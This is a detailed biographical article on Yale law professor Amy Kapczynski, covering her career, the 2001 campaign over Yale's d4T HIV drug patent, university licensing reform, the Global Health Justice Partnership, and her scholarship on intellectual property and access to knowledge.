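# Amy Kapczynski: from access-to-medicines lawyer to Yale Law School professor

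## Career in outline, with the legal terms it involves

Amy Kapczynski is an American legal scholar and the John Thomas Smith Professor of Law at Yale Law School. She works on intellectual property (the law of patents, copyrights and trade secrets), health, and how law distributes economic power. In 2001, as a 26-year-old first-year law student at Yale, she helped lead a campaign over d4T (stavudine, sold as Zerit), an HIV drug that Yale had patented and Bristol-Myers Squibb sold. The company promised not to enforce the patent in South Africa, and Salon's *Amy and Goliath* (2001) reported that it was the first drug company to make such a concession on an AIDS medicine.

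Her scholarship has kept to the questions the campaign raised about who controls knowledge that other people need and how the law came to give them that control. She now helps run two programmes at Yale. The Global Health Justice Partnership (GHJP) joins law and public health and includes a student clinic. The LPE Project promotes law and political economy (LPE), a school of legal thought that studies how law creates and distributes economic power. In the LPE Project's *Amy Kapczynski*, an undated first-person biography, she credits two activist groups with ideas that still shape her work: ACT UP, the American AIDS protest movement, and the Treatment Action Campaign, which fought for HIV treatment in South Africa. From them she took the view that politics largely determines who is healthy.

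| Year | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1996 | A.B., Princeton University |
| 1997 | M.Phil., University of Cambridge |
| 1998 | M.A., Queen Mary and Westfield College, University of London |
| 2003 | J.D. (the American professional law degree), Yale Law School |
| 2003–04 | Clerk to Judge Guido Calabresi, US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit |
| 2005–06 | Clerk to Justices Sandra Day O'Connor and Stephen Breyer, US Supreme Court |
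| 2007–11 | Assistant professor, University of California, Berkeley, School of Law |
| January 2012 | Associate professor, Yale Law School |
| 2025 | John Thomas Smith Professor of Law, Yale Law School |

Princeton and Yale publications confirm the degrees of 1996 and 2003. The years of the two British degrees, the Calabresi clerkship and the Berkeley post come from a profile on a jobs site, AcademicJobs' *Rate My Professor Amy Kapczynski*. Her contributor biography at HuffPost lists the same degrees and jobs but dates only her arrival at Yale. The AcademicJobs profile agrees with better sources where they overlap, so its other dates are probably right. It lists no post for 2004–05 or 2006–07.

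### Education

Kapczynski graduated *summa cum laude* from Princeton with a certificate in women's studies, according to AcademicJobs. She then went to Cambridge on a Marshall scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in Britain, and earned a second master's degree in London.

Kapczynski describes her route into law as "long, even circuitous". She says she spent formative years studying political theory and several kinds of critical thought. These included the Frankfurt School, a circle of German social theorists who examined how capitalism shapes culture and consciousness, as well as queer theory, psychoanalytic theory and postcolonial theory, which traces the lasting effects of empire. She also studied Marxist feminism, which connects the position of women to the way an economy organises work, including unpaid care work. She still uses some of this vocabulary in her legal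 writing. She hopes to promote "non-reformist reforms", a phrase that goes back to the French social theorist André Gorz. It means changes that bring some immediate relief and also shift power, so that larger changes become possible later.

After studying theory, Kapczynski spent several years working in institutions and movements. According to Salon, this included working for an AIDS organisation in London, researching a *60 Minutes II* television report on the epidemic in Africa, and travelling to South Africa for a human rights organisation at Bard College in New York State. She therefore already knew the epidemic at first hand when she began studying law at Yale in 2000. According to AcademicJobs, while a student she co-founded a group called the Yale AIDS Network and became an articles editor of the *Yale Law Journal*, one of the students who choose and edit the scholarship it publishes.

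### Clerkships

A law clerk in the United States is usually a recent law graduate who spends a year assisting a judge. Kapczynski clerked first for Guido Calabresi, a judge on the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. He was a former dean of Yale Law School and an early figure in the economic analysis of law, an approach whose influence law and political economy (LPE) scholars later criticised.

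Her year at the Supreme Court began in the autumn of 2005. Princeton University's *Behind the scenes at high court* (2006), an article about five alumni who clerked there that year, explains the work. An associate justice typically has four clerks, who advise on which cases the Court should take, prepare the justice for argument and draft opinions, though the justices make the decisions. Jeffrey Pojanowski, one of the five, described the job as "somewhere between research assistant and a less-experienced interlocutor". It paid $63,335, and law firms were offering departing clerks signing bonuses of $200,000.

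O'Connor left the Court during that term, on 31 January 2006 (Harvard Law School, 2007), and Samuel Alito took her seat. Retired justices may keep a clerk. O'Connor kept Kapczynski, who helped her with speeches, research and other writing, while a fellow clerk, Benjamin Horwich, moved to Alito's chambers. The O'Connor Institute's *Amy N. Kapczynski* lists three majority opinions that O'Connor issued in the months before she left. *Schaffer v. Weast* settled who carries the burden of proof when parents and a school district dispute a disabled child's education plan. *Lockhart v. United States* allowed the government to take old student debts out of Social Security payments, and *Ayotte v. Planned Parenthood* concerned a New Hampshire law on telling parents before a minor has an abortion. The list matches opinions to clerks by date alone, so it does not show which of the three, if any, Kapczynski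 worked on.

The clerkship with Breyer is harder to date. HuffPost and the University of Toronto's faculty profile, *Amy Kapczynski*, list it, and AcademicJobs puts both Supreme Court clerkships in 2005–06. Princeton's July 2006 article describes her as still working for O'Connor and does not mention Breyer. It remains unclear how she divided her time between the two justices and why she served both.

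### Academic posts and present roles

Kapczynski taught first at Berkeley and then at Yale, which she joined in January 2012. The Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2012) announced her arrival and listed her interests as international law, intellectual property and global health. She now puts political economy first when describing her work, though it was not on that list. She teaches intellectual property law, a course on law and political economy, and a practicum on health and justice, in which students take on practical legal projects. In 2022 Yale Law Women, a student organisation, gave her its Faculty Excellence Award for her teaching.

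The law school announced her named chair, a senior professorship that carries a donor's or honoree's name, in the Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (November/December 2025). Alvin Klevorick, who taught law and economics at Yale, holds the same title, with emeritus status.

Outside the classroom, Kapczynski has testified before state and federal legislatures and written for newspapers and magazines, most often on health. With two medical researchers, Joe Ross and Harlan Krumholz, and the media lawyer David Schulz, she ran the Collaboration for Research Integrity and Transparency, which lobbied and sued to make clinical trial results public. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Amy Kapczynski* lists two books she edited, *Access to Knowledge in the Age of Intellectual Property* (2010, with Gaëlle Krikorian) and *Rethinking Law* (2022).

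Kapczynski is on leave from Yale Law School in fall 2026, according to the school's 2026–27 faculty list. The University of Toronto's law faculty lists her as a visiting professor but doesn't give a term. The visit may fall within her leave, but neither university says so.

Sources differ on Kapczynski's title at the LPE Project. The University of Toronto and AcademicJobs call her "Faculty Director", while the LPE Project itself, the American Academy and, in late 2025, the Yale Alumni Magazine have called her a co-director. Toronto's profile includes her new chair, so it cannot be much older than the magazine's notice and may well be newer. She may have become sole director in the meantime, or the title in the profile may be imprecise. Co-director is the safer description because it appears in a dated Yale publication. Recent profiles consistently describe her as sharing the directorship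 of the GHJP.

### Patents, licences and the price of a drug

A patent is a right that a government grants to an inventor, normally for twenty years from the date of application. It lets the owner stop anyone else from making, using or selling the invention. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how the invention works.

Suppose a pill costs $1 to make, 100 patients can pay $20 for it, and another 900 can pay only $2. If a company with a patent sets one price for everybody, it makes $1,900 by charging $20 (100 sales at a profit of $19) and $1,000 by charging $2 (1,000 sales at a profit of $1). It will therefore charge $20, and 900 people will go without the pill even though they could pay more than it costs to make. If other companies could sell the same pill, competition would push the price down towards $1.

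In 2001, the Indian manufacturer Cipla said it could supply a three-drug HIV treatment in South Africa, including a copy of d4T, for about $350 per patient a year. Salon put the price of the treatment in the United States and Europe at $10,000 to $15,000. Patents did not account for the whole gap, because Cipla was quoting a price for a much poorer country and had not paid for the research behind the drugs. Still, the offer suggests that manufacturing accounted for only a few per cent of what American patients paid.

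Drug companies reply that the $1,900 in the example is the reward meant to persuade someone to discover and test the pill, and that a company that expected rivals to copy it at once might never begin. Some supporters of access to medicines, the movement to make essential drugs affordable, accept patents in rich countries, where the companies make most of their money, but object to enforcing them in poor ones. Others doubt that high prices are a good way to pay for research anywhere.

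The owner of a patent does not have to make the product, and universities almost never do. They license their inventions to companies and collect a share of the sales. Under an exclusive licence, the owner lets only one company make and sell the invention. Yale had given Bristol-Myers Squibb an exclusive licence for d4T, so when the medical charity Doctors Without Borders asked the university for permission to use cheaper copies, Yale replied that only the company could respond.

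Those copies were generic drugs, which are versions of a medicine made by a company other than the patent holder or its licensee. Generics usually go on sale when the patent expires, but they can be sold sooner if the owner agrees not to enforce it or if the country never granted one.

### TRIPS and trade secrets

For much of the twentieth century, a country could decline to patent medicines. India did so from the 1970s, so companies such as Cipla could lawfully copy drugs patented elsewhere. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) ended that choice for most of its members by setting minimum standards of patent, copyright and trade secret protection. India had until 2005 to comply on medicines. A government that thinks another member has not met these standards can bring a complaint, and trade sanctions may follow if it wins.

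TRIPS lets governments issue a compulsory licence, an order that allows someone to make a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for payment to the owner. TRIPS does not limit these licences to emergencies, but an emergency excuses a government from negotiating with the patent owner first. Salon described the provision more narrowly in 2001, as a power to suspend patents temporarily during a national emergency. The broader power matters for a disease such as AIDS, which lasts for decades and which a government may be reluctant to declare an emergency. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, had refused to do so.

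A trade secret, almost the opposite of a patent, is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it confidential. The holder files no application, and the protection has no fixed end date. It ends if the information becomes public, and a rival who works the information out independently is free to use it. One medicine can involve both kinds of right. The patent on a drug discloses the molecule, while the company keeps secret the details of producing it reliably in bulk. When the patent expires, a generic manufacturer may still have to work out the process for itself. Companies have also treated clinical trial results as confidential, and Kapczynski and her colleagues at the Collaboration for Research Integrity and Transparency went to court to open these records.

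## Access to medicines: the Yale patent campaign and the Global Health Justice Partnership

The access to medicines movement, which works largely by limiting or getting around patents, had an urgent case in South Africa, where about 500,000 people needed HIV drugs in 2000 and roughly 1 per cent of them were getting any. *Addressing Global Health Inequities* (2005), by Kapczynski, Chaifetz and colleagues, gives these figures and also recounts the Yale campaign.

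### The request to Yale

Kapczynski attended the World AIDS Conference in Durban in July 2000, shortly before she started law school. About 5,000 demonstrators demanded treatment there. She told Salon that, while a panel at a parallel meeting for women discussed the side effects of HIV drugs, she realised that many of the women listening had no drugs. In Durban she also met Toby Kasper, who ran the access to medicines programme of Doctors Without Borders.

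The charity wanted to start a pilot treatment programme in a township outside Cape Town. Brand-name d4T cost over $1,600 per patient a year in South Africa. An Indian company had offered a generic for about 3 per cent of that, but the South African patent made it illegal to accept. In December 2000 the charity asked Bristol-Myers Squibb for permission to import copies. The head of the company's South African division replied that its policy was "to rely upon its patents to protect its interests", according to KFF Health News' *Advocates, Students Lobby Yale University to Allow South Africa to Import Stavudine*.

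On 14 February 2001 the charity wrote to Yale, which owned the patent. Kasper had emailed Kapczynski and another law student, Marco Simons, to tell them the letter was coming and ask them to rally students and faculty. Jon Soderstrom, who ran the university's licensing office, refused the charity's request on 28 February, citing the company's exclusive licence. Simons told the Yale Daily News that the university should let lawyers read the contract and, if it proved "iron-clad", put moral and political pressure on the company. Soderstrom would not release the contract. The licence was worth about $40 million a year to Yale, nearly all of it from sales in rich countries.

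Kapczynski researched the licence terms and tipped off the student newspaper. She also visited William Prusoff, the 80-year-old pharmacologist who had discovered that d4T worked against HIV. He had made millions from the patent, but to her surprise he supported her. Meanwhile, graduate students who already objected to Yale's corporate ties collected 600 signatures on a petition.

On 9 March Doctors Without Borders wrote again, using Kapczynski's research. (Salon names Kasper as the writer, but Kapczynski's 2005 article cites the letter under the name of his colleague Eric Goemaere.) Yale's own policy required its licences to "benefit society in general" and to guard against a company that failed to market an invention effectively. Doctors Without Borders argued that a licence which ignored 90 per cent of the market for d4T did neither. The argument was legally uncertain, because Yale's contract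 with the company had no clause about price, but it was hard to answer in public because the group was asking Yale only to follow its own rules.

Yale said the same day that it had "removed all barriers" on its side and hoped the company would make the drug available. On 12 March the *New York Times* reported that Prusoff would "strongly support" the students. Bristol-Myers Squibb gave in on 14 March, promising not to enforce the patent in South Africa and cutting the price of d4T in Africa to 15 cents a day. Salon dates the announcement to 15 March, the day newspapers carried the story.

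### How far the price fell, and why

Chokshi's *Improving Access to Medicines in Poor Countries* (2006) later put the price cut at 30-fold, and a presentation by Lopes, a Brazilian campaigner, put it at 96 per cent. These figures are nearly equivalent, and both are about right for South Africa, where the price fell from just over $1,600 a year to about $54. However, the starting figure comes from Doctors Without Borders' own letter. *Major Victory for HIV/AIDS Activists* (2001), a press release from the Treatment Action Campaign, gives a starting price of over $3 a day, which would make the cut at least 20-fold.

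The price fell less elsewhere in Africa. HIV Treatment Bulletin's *Bristol-Myers Squibb offers to sell AIDS drugs in Africa at below cost*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* report from 15 March 2001, says the new price was about a fifth of the discounted price the company had offered in Africa since the previous summer. Countries that had accepted that discount therefore saw the price fall about fivefold. UAEM's *This World AIDS Day, Let's Reflect on Progress and Demand Action* wrongly applies the 30-fold figure to all of sub-Saharan Africa.

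A later Yale Daily News article makes a different mistake. It gives the price of d4T as $10,000 to $15,000 a year, which was the price of the whole three-drug treatment in rich countries. On its own, d4T sold for $3,589 a year in the United States and Europe.

The promise on the patent took longer to have an effect. Bristol-Myers Squibb's only d4T patent in sub-Saharan Africa was in South Africa, so other countries in the region could already buy copies legally. Generic d4T became available in South Africa in 2003.

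Kasper said the developments at Yale "could not have happened without Amy Kapczynski". A Bristol-Myers Squibb spokesperson told the *Wall Street Journal* that the student protests had not compelled the company's decision. Salon thought the timing suggested they had, but other events in those weeks may also have influenced it. Cipla had announced its cheap three-drug treatment in February, and Merck had cut the African price of two HIV drugs a week before Bristol-Myers Squibb acted. A lawsuit by 39 drug companies, including Bristol-Myers Squibb, against South Africa's medicines law was drawing protests and was due in court on 5 March. Kapczynski told Salon that "they were thinking about a price cut anyway".

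The campaign explains the patent concession better than it explains the price cut. Other companies were lowering prices, but none had given up a patent on an AIDS drug, and Bristol-Myers Squibb had refused to do so in December. By March, the letters, the inventor and the newspapers had led Yale, which owned the patent, to press the company to change its mind. A Yale Daily News editorial asked how long the university would have taken without the international press. Simons later recalled that the students were "basically declaring victory" by their first public event.

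Kapczynski was central to the work at Yale, though Kasper planned the request and Prusoff gave support that no one else could. Kasper, who praised her, was also her ally.

The 39 companies dropped their lawsuit on 19 April. Salon called the d4T decision critical to that outcome. Kapczynski and her co-authors wrote more cautiously that it "may have helped create a tipping point". In *Law and Global Governance of Infectious Disease* (2025), Kavanagh, Gil Abinader and colleagues attribute the eventual fall of more than 99 per cent in HIV drug prices to government orders overriding patents, generic factories in many countries, voluntary licences and international funding. Think Global Health's *Student-Led Activism Transforming the Access to Medicines Movement* calls the Yale students "a small but important part" of a global effort, which seems fair.

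### The objections and her replies

Students wanted Yale's future licences to let the university step in during a health emergency, but Yale's officials worried that this would hurt research. Soderstrom and Ian Shapiro, who chaired the committee on patents, told the Yale Daily News that such a clause would discourage companies from paying for the trials a drug needs, so some drugs might never reach anyone. Robert Goldberg, a health policy analyst, and the journalist Andrew Sullivan made the same case about the whole industry, arguing that lower profits would mean less research and fewer new medicines.

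Kapczynski replied that companies should disclose their accounts, and that they spent two to three times as much on marketing as on research. This does not fully answer the objection, because a company that loses income may still cut research before marketing. She gave a better answer in her 2005 article, which was that low- and middle-income countries supplied only 5 to 7 per cent of the American brand-name industry's profits, so allowing generics there would cost it little. The share was smaller still for AIDS drugs, with Africa, Asia and Australia together accounting for $108.5 million of the $3.7 billion spent on them in 2000. Yale reported no loss of revenue from the South African concession.

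Goldberg suspected that the activists' real target was prices in the United States. Kapczynski did not entirely deny this, saying that Americans might now demand "an honest accounting" of how companies set them. The small size of poor countries' markets does not address that concern, and she later proposed a way to lower American prices too.

Goldberg also predicted that cheap copies would end up in Europe and the United States. Kapczynski's article replied that nobody had found substantial flows of medicines from poor countries to rich ones, and that giving the pills different packaging, colours and shapes would make illegal imports easier to spot. Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had the most to lose from smuggled d4T, said in 2001 that it was not overly concerned.

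Goldberg also raised the state of African health services. He thought that half of any free AIDS drugs would be stolen and a quarter wasted or misused, and that careless use would breed resistant strains of HIV. He preferred prevention, along with the drug AZT to stop mothers from infecting their babies. Kapczynski called the image of dumping drugs "a tired red herring" and pointed to United Nations talks about buying and distributing them in bulk.

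At first the South African government seemed to prove Goldberg right. Days after the companies dropped their lawsuit, its health minister said HIV drugs would not be a priority. The Treatment Action Campaign then took the government to court and won a ruling requiring it to provide medicine to prevent mothers from passing on HIV. A national treatment programme followed in 2003, with generic d4T as a key component. The programme had reached about 27,000 people by early 2005, well short of the 50,000 the government had planned to treat by the end of 2004. But Goldberg's larger prediction was wrong, since about three-quarters of people with HIV worldwide now receive treatment, according to Kavanagh and colleagues.

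### From one patent to university licensing

The students turned the campaign into an organisation, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM). According to UAEM's staff page, Kapczynski founded it with other students in 2002, though the group elsewhere gives 2001, the year of the campaign. The page also names Sara Aviel, a Yale undergraduate who helped lead the d4T effort, as a founder.

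Once Yale had signed an exclusive licence, it could do little except plead with the company. The 2005 article, which Kapczynski wrote with Samantha Chaifetz, Zachary Katz and Yochai Benkler, proposed that universities settle the terms of access before signing. The university would still license its invention to a drug company, which would keep its monopoly in rich countries. Under the proposed "equitable access licence", any generic manufacturer could give notice that it meant to supply low- and middle-income countries, then make and sell the drug there for a small royalty without infringing the patents.

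The company that develops a drug usually adds patents of its own, so it would not be enough for a university to avoid patenting in poor countries. The licence would therefore also cover products derived from the university's invention. The authors took this idea from "copyleft" software licences, which let people alter a program on condition that they pass on the same freedom to others. They rejected the simpler rule of requiring the company to sell at cost, because a university would have to audit the company and perhaps sue it, and because generic firms had usually undercut "at cost" prices.

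The licence would not transfer manufacturing trade secrets. The authors admitted that this could be a serious problem for biologics, which are medicines made from living cells and are hard to copy without the original company's materials and know-how. They suggested that universities might need a joint body to manage such cases.

A second kind of licence covered diseases that attract little research because the patients are poor. At the time, the most common drug for African sleeping sickness contained arsenic and killed up to 5 per cent of the people who took it. The licence would let scientists anywhere use a university's patented tools to study neglected diseases and sell the resulting products in poorer countries. It would remove a legal obstacle but would not fund the research.

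Kapczynski also worked on the law behind university patenting. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 encourages American universities to patent inventions from publicly funded research. *Is Bayh-Dole Good for Developing Countries?* (So, Sampat and colleagues, 2008), which she co-wrote, urged governments considering similar laws to treat the American experience as a warning.

Yale did change its practice, and Soderstrom, who had signed the 2001 refusal, later told the Yale Daily News that the d4T episode had led to the changes. Licensing officers from 12 universities drew up a statement of nine principles in 2007, and Yale and Boston University drafted a more specific one in 2009. Yale's default became not to seek patents in low- and lower-middle-income countries. In 2014 it put some kind of access provision into nine of its 11 exclusive licences. Karunakara (2012), then the international president of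 Doctors Without Borders, counted 40 major research universities that had committed to open licensing for poorer countries.

These provisions are weaker than the 2005 proposal. In some cases the company keeps its patent and only promises not to enforce it. Justin Mendoza, who led UAEM's Yale chapter, pointed out that a generic firm may never learn of this promise and so will not risk making the drug. Yale still keeps its contracts confidential, as it did in 2001, so outsiders cannot easily check what it has secured. None of the 2014 licences covered a drug as important as d4T. Neglected diseases have gained even less. According to UAEM's 2015 report card, Yale spent about 0.04 per cent of its biomedical research money on them.

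### The Global Health Justice Partnership

The GHJP began in 2012 as a small clinic run jointly by Yale's law school and its School of Public Health. Gregg Gonsalves, one of its founders, told the Yale Daily News that many health problems are "deeply entrenched with law and government", so students need to learn both. He and Alice Miller direct it with Kapczynski.

Students in the clinic take a seminar and work in groups, each on its own project and usually with an outside partner. A clinical fellow supervises the practical work. The Well Project's *Yale Clinical Fellowship in Global Health Justice*, a job advertisement, says the fellow also helps choose projects and develop teaching materials. For one early project, students went to South Africa to study mineworkers with lung disease and wrote a report calling for reform of the compensation system. Ryan Boyko, who was on that trip, said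 the hardest part was writing in a detached academic voice while to some extent taking a side.

In her LPE Project biography, Kapczynski lists hepatitis C medicines and PrEP among the clinic's major successes, without giving details. PrEP, short for pre-exposure prophylaxis, is medicine that people take to avoid catching HIV. Gilead Sciences' Truvada was the first drug approved for PrEP in the United States, and in 2019 it cost roughly $1,600 to $2,000 a month.

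Gilead held patents on Truvada, but the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had patented its use for PrEP. The activist group PrEP4All investigated these government patents and asked Christopher Morten, a patent expert at the GHJP, to review them. POZ reported in March 2019 that he saw no reason to doubt their validity and thought Gilead was infringing them. Kapczynski said that money from enforcing the patents could fund universal access to PrEP in the United States. Gilead said the patents were invalid, partly because doctors were already prescribing Truvada for prevention before the CDC applied for them.

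The federal government sued Gilead later in 2019. It sought up to $691 million for Truvada and $311 million for a related drug, Descovy, according to *Gilead Sciences, US government settle patent case over HIV prevention drugs*. The advocates had wanted this lawsuit, but the CDC and Gilead had discussed the patents before the campaign became public, so it is difficult to say how much the GHJP contributed.

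The government lost its case in May 2023, when a Delaware jury found that the patents were invalid and that Gilead had not infringed them. Another federal court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government had breached five contracts with the company by applying for the patents. Fierce Pharma's *Gilead settles with US government in long-running patent dust-up over PrEP meds* reports that the two sides settled in January 2025 without disclosing the full terms. The government dropped its appeal, and Gilead (2025) said it would receive a licence to current and future government PrEP patents. Public health advocates complained that the deal shortchanged taxpayers, according to ASCP's *Advocates Criticize US Government's Settlement Of Lawsuit Against Gilead* (2025). The campaign drew attention to the price of PrEP but did not lead to the fund Kapczynski had hoped for.

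The GHJP also documented and challenged quarantines that American states imposed during the West African Ebola epidemic. Connecticut's governor, Dannel Malloy, signed a quarantine order in autumn 2014, while he was running for re-election. Claims Journal's *Connecticut Governor, Health Officials Sued Over Ebola Quarantines* (2016) quotes a leader of the state's Liberian community as saying that neighbours had asked Liberians to stay away from work and keep their children off school buses. Kapczynski was one of the lawyers for the plaintiffs who sued over the quarantines, including Yale public health students who had returned from Liberia.

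They lost in the district court in 2017 and again on appeal in August 2020. The appeals court relied on qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. The judges therefore never decided whether the quarantines were legal, as the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog's *Circuit rejects constitutional challenge to Ebola quarantines* (2020) explains. By then COVID-19 had made the limits of quarantine powers a pressing question nationwide.

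Alongside the GHJP, Kapczynski helped run the Collaboration for Research Integrity and Transparency, which dealt with access to clinical trial data. If a company publishes only its favourable results, patients who can afford a drug may still not know how well it works.

### Government patent use

In 2016 Kapczynski took up drug prices in the United States. New medicines could cure nearly everyone with hepatitis C, a potentially fatal liver infection, but their list price was close to $100,000. She argued that Congress had already provided a remedy in 28 U.S.C. § 1498. The law lets the federal government use any patented invention without the owner's permission, and the owner may claim "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot stop the use. It works much like eminent domain, the power to take private land for public purposes and pay for it.

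*A Prescription for Excessive Drug Pricing*, which Brennan and Kapczynski wrote with two others, applied the law to hepatitis C. The government would buy generic versions of the drugs for federal health programmes and pay the patent holder a royalty. Indian suppliers were selling a 12-week course of one of the drugs, sofosbuvir, for under $500, while the American list price was $84,000, so the government could have saved a large amount even after paying a generous royalty. Kapczynski and Aaron Kesselheim, a specialist in drug policy, also made the case for using the law in *Health Affairs*.

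The main objection is again about innovation. *Government Appropriation Of Breakthrough Drug Patent Rights Would Deter Biopharmaceutical R&D* (2016), a reply to the *Health Affairs* article, argues that companies will invest less in breakthrough drugs if the government can take away their exclusive rights once the drugs succeed. Kapczynski and Kesselheim answered that the effect on innovation would be minimal. They could not rely on the argument that had worked for South Africa, because drug companies earn much of their money in the United States.

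The disagreement therefore depends on the size of the royalty. Companies still have a reason to invest if it covers the cost of research, including the many drugs that fail, but a lower royalty would save the government more and make the objection stronger. Companies must also guess in advance what a court will award, and that uncertainty could discourage some investment.

The two sides also disagree about how the government has used the law in the past. According to the 2016 reply, it had used the law only for selected military and national security purposes. Kapczynski's article presents evidence that the government relied on it "numerous times" in the 1960s to buy cheaper generic drugs, as summarised on the patent law blog Written Description (2016). That precedent makes the proposal less novel than its opponents suggest, though buying generics occasionally is a smaller step than using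 the power against the industry's most profitable new medicines.

The idea spread among campaigners. In March 2022 eight public interest groups petitioned the US health secretary to use his existing powers to lower drug prices, according to *Section 1498(a) Is Not a Rx* (Kresh, 2022), which opposes using the law this way. The government has been more willing to override patents to develop a medicine than to make one cheaper. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, it let Moderna use other companies' patented technology to produce a vaccine.

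## Access to knowledge and the critique of intellectual property

Kapczynski's work on drug patents brought her into contact with people who had run into similar laws in other fields. Access to knowledge (A2K) is a coalition of campaigns on medicines, software, education and culture that oppose the expansion of intellectual property. A campaigner for medicines wants patients to be able to afford treatment and may have no opinion about copyright. A2K asks more broadly when anyone should be able to stop others from using information, whether in a drug, a seed, a program or a textbook.

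### How the coalition formed

Economic theories of politics suggested that no such coalition would appear. Stronger patents and copyrights bring large gains to a few companies, which lobby hard for them. The costs are spread across millions of people, many of whom do not yet know they will bear them. Yochai Benkler, later Kapczynski's co-author on university licensing, wrote in 2003 that these users would never band together to expand their rights.

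In *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property* (2008), Kapczynski tried to explain why farmers, programmers and students had mobilized over intellectual property. More than 500,000 farmers demonstrated in Bangalore in 1993 against TRIPS and exclusive rights in seeds. Programmers helped defeat a European Union directive on software patents. Two students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania posted a company's internal memos about flaws in its voting machines, won in court after the company accused them of infringing copyright, and started a "free culture" movement on other campuses.

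These groups began working together in 2004, when Brazil and Argentina asked the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, to pay more attention to the needs of developing countries. More than 500 people signed a declaration supporting the idea, and campaigners drafted an Access to Knowledge Treaty the next year. Kapczynski took part in the discussions that produced the draft, so she was writing about a coalition she belonged to.

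Her explanation begins with what sociologists call framing, the work of interpreting a problem so that people can organise around it. Different groups framed the problem of HIV drug prices in South Africa differently. Senior government officials denied that HIV caused AIDS, and drug companies said the price reflected the cost of research. Activists blamed patent law, which gave them something in common with farmers who could not save seed.

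Kapczynski argues that industry had supplied the common frame of intellectual property. Film studios, publishers, software firms and drug makers once saw one another as "strange bedfellows". They came to describe themselves as intellectual property industries, called unauthorised copying theft, and together secured the TRIPS agreement. People restricted by the new rules now had the same treaties to oppose and the same meetings to attend.

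Campaigners also borrowed the industries' arguments. When companies complained about piracy, farmers' groups accused them of "biopiracy" for patenting products of plants such as the neem tree, which people in India had long used as a pesticide. Drug companies said patents would pay for research that poor countries needed, and campaigners replied that roughly 90 per cent of research money went to diseases causing 10 per cent of the world's disease burden.

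Organising around intellectual property also narrowed the coalition's demands. For example, A2K groups discussed education mainly in terms of copyright exceptions and did not campaign for access to education in general.

Richard Stallman, a founder of the free software movement, thought the groups were dealing with "issues that have little in common". He said that access to medicines was a question of price, while farmers and programmers wanted the freedom to save seed or write software. The groups also disagreed about traditional knowledge. Many wanted a public domain open to everyone, but some advocates for indigenous peoples wanted a right to stop outsiders from using their communities' knowledge.

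Kapczynski shows convincingly how arguments passed from one group to another. It is harder to say how much the framing mattered because, as she acknowledges, the internet and cheaper air travel made organising easier in the same years.

### The 2010 anthology

Two years later, in *Access to Knowledge in the Age of Intellectual Property* (2010), Kapczynski and Krikorian asked whether A2K was "more than an agenda for those opposed to restrictions on intellectual property". The publisher calls the 646-page collection, which was also available as a free download, the first anthology of the movement. Its four parts cover the emergence of A2K politics and the movement's concepts, strategies and possible futures.

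Gaëlle Krikorian's introduction describes A2K as a field of activism. Kapczynski's chapter, *Access to Knowledge: A Conceptual Genealogy*, traces the ideas that participants used to explain what they shared and to challenge the usual justification for intellectual property. Two of the movement's main ideas were the "public domain" and the "commons", which, as the legal scholar James Boyle had pointed out, suggest different things. Anyone may use material in the public domain, while a group manages a commons under its own rules. Kapczynski leaves the matter partly open and ends the chapter by asking what kind of freedom A2K demands.

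### Whether prices should guide research

*The Macroeconomics Of Intellectual Property* (2023) gives the usual argument for intellectual property, which is that people need encouragement to produce and spread knowledge. The drug companies' defence of patents also applies to any other information that is expensive to create and cheap to copy. Governments could pay for its creation instead, but defenders of intellectual property ask how officials would know what to fund or how much to spend. With patents, nobody has to make those decisions centrally, because companies invest in what they expect people to buy.

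Kapczynski challenges this defence in *The Cost of Price* (2012). Her argument runs as follows:

1. Legal scholars concentrate on intellectual property because they believe prices guide the production of information more efficiently than the alternatives.
2. Economics gives no reason to assume this in advance. Government funding may be just as efficient, and so may commons-based production, in which people share their work freely, as they do on Wikipedia.
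3. Relying on prices can deny poor people the use of existing inventions and steer new research away from their needs.
4. Sellers who rely on prices want to charge different buyers different amounts, which gives them a reason to collect personal information.
5. If fairness and privacy matter as well as efficiency, scholars should pay less attention to intellectual property and more to the alternatives.

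In the earlier pill example, a company that had to set one price made a profit of $1,900 by selling to 100 patients at $20. If it could also sell to the other 900 at $2, its profit would be $2,800 and everyone would get the pill. But it would have to collect personal information to find out who could afford $20. The objection is that websites that charge nothing also collect personal data, usually to sell advertising, so removing the price does not by itself protect anyone's privacy.

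In a 2012 post on Written Description, one of her former research assistants notes that Kapczynski does not claim any one mechanism is best. Her second step is similarly modest, since it removes a reason for preferring patents but does not show that the alternatives work.

### Influenza research without patents

In *Order Without Intellectual Property Law* (2017), Kapczynski studies the World Health Organization's influenza network, drawing on archives, patent records and about three dozen interviews. Scholars had already studied magicians, comedians and French chefs, who create new work with little help from intellectual property law. Sceptics such as Jonathan Barnett and Robert Merges replied that informal rules fail once a group grows large or its work becomes valuable. Kapczynski answers them with the influenza network, which is a harder case than the earlier examples.

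Flu viruses change constantly, so scientists must keep updating the vaccine to match the strains in circulation. More than 140 national laboratories in over 110 countries collect nose and throat swabs from patients and test them for flu. They send typical and unusual viruses to a collaborating centre, a larger laboratory in Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne, Memphis or Tokyo, which analyses them in more depth and shares the results. Twice a year, scientists from these centres meet other experts, without manufacturers present, to recommend strains for the next vaccines. Laboratories then prepare versions of the viruses that grow well in factories and give them to manufacturers free of charge.

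The network also responds to emergencies. In 1997 a three-year-old boy in Hong Kong caught H5N1, a bird flu that nobody had seen in humans before. Scientists from the network helped trace it to poultry and recommended killing every chicken in the city. The government killed 1.5 million in four days, and human cases there stopped.

Governments pay for almost all of this work, at an estimated cost of $56 million a year. Scientists told Kapczynski that they took part to protect public health, satisfy their curiosity and earn credit. Credit also helps them raise money. The head of the laboratory in Madagascar said that when papers acknowledged his team, he could show the health ministry that the team's work had value.

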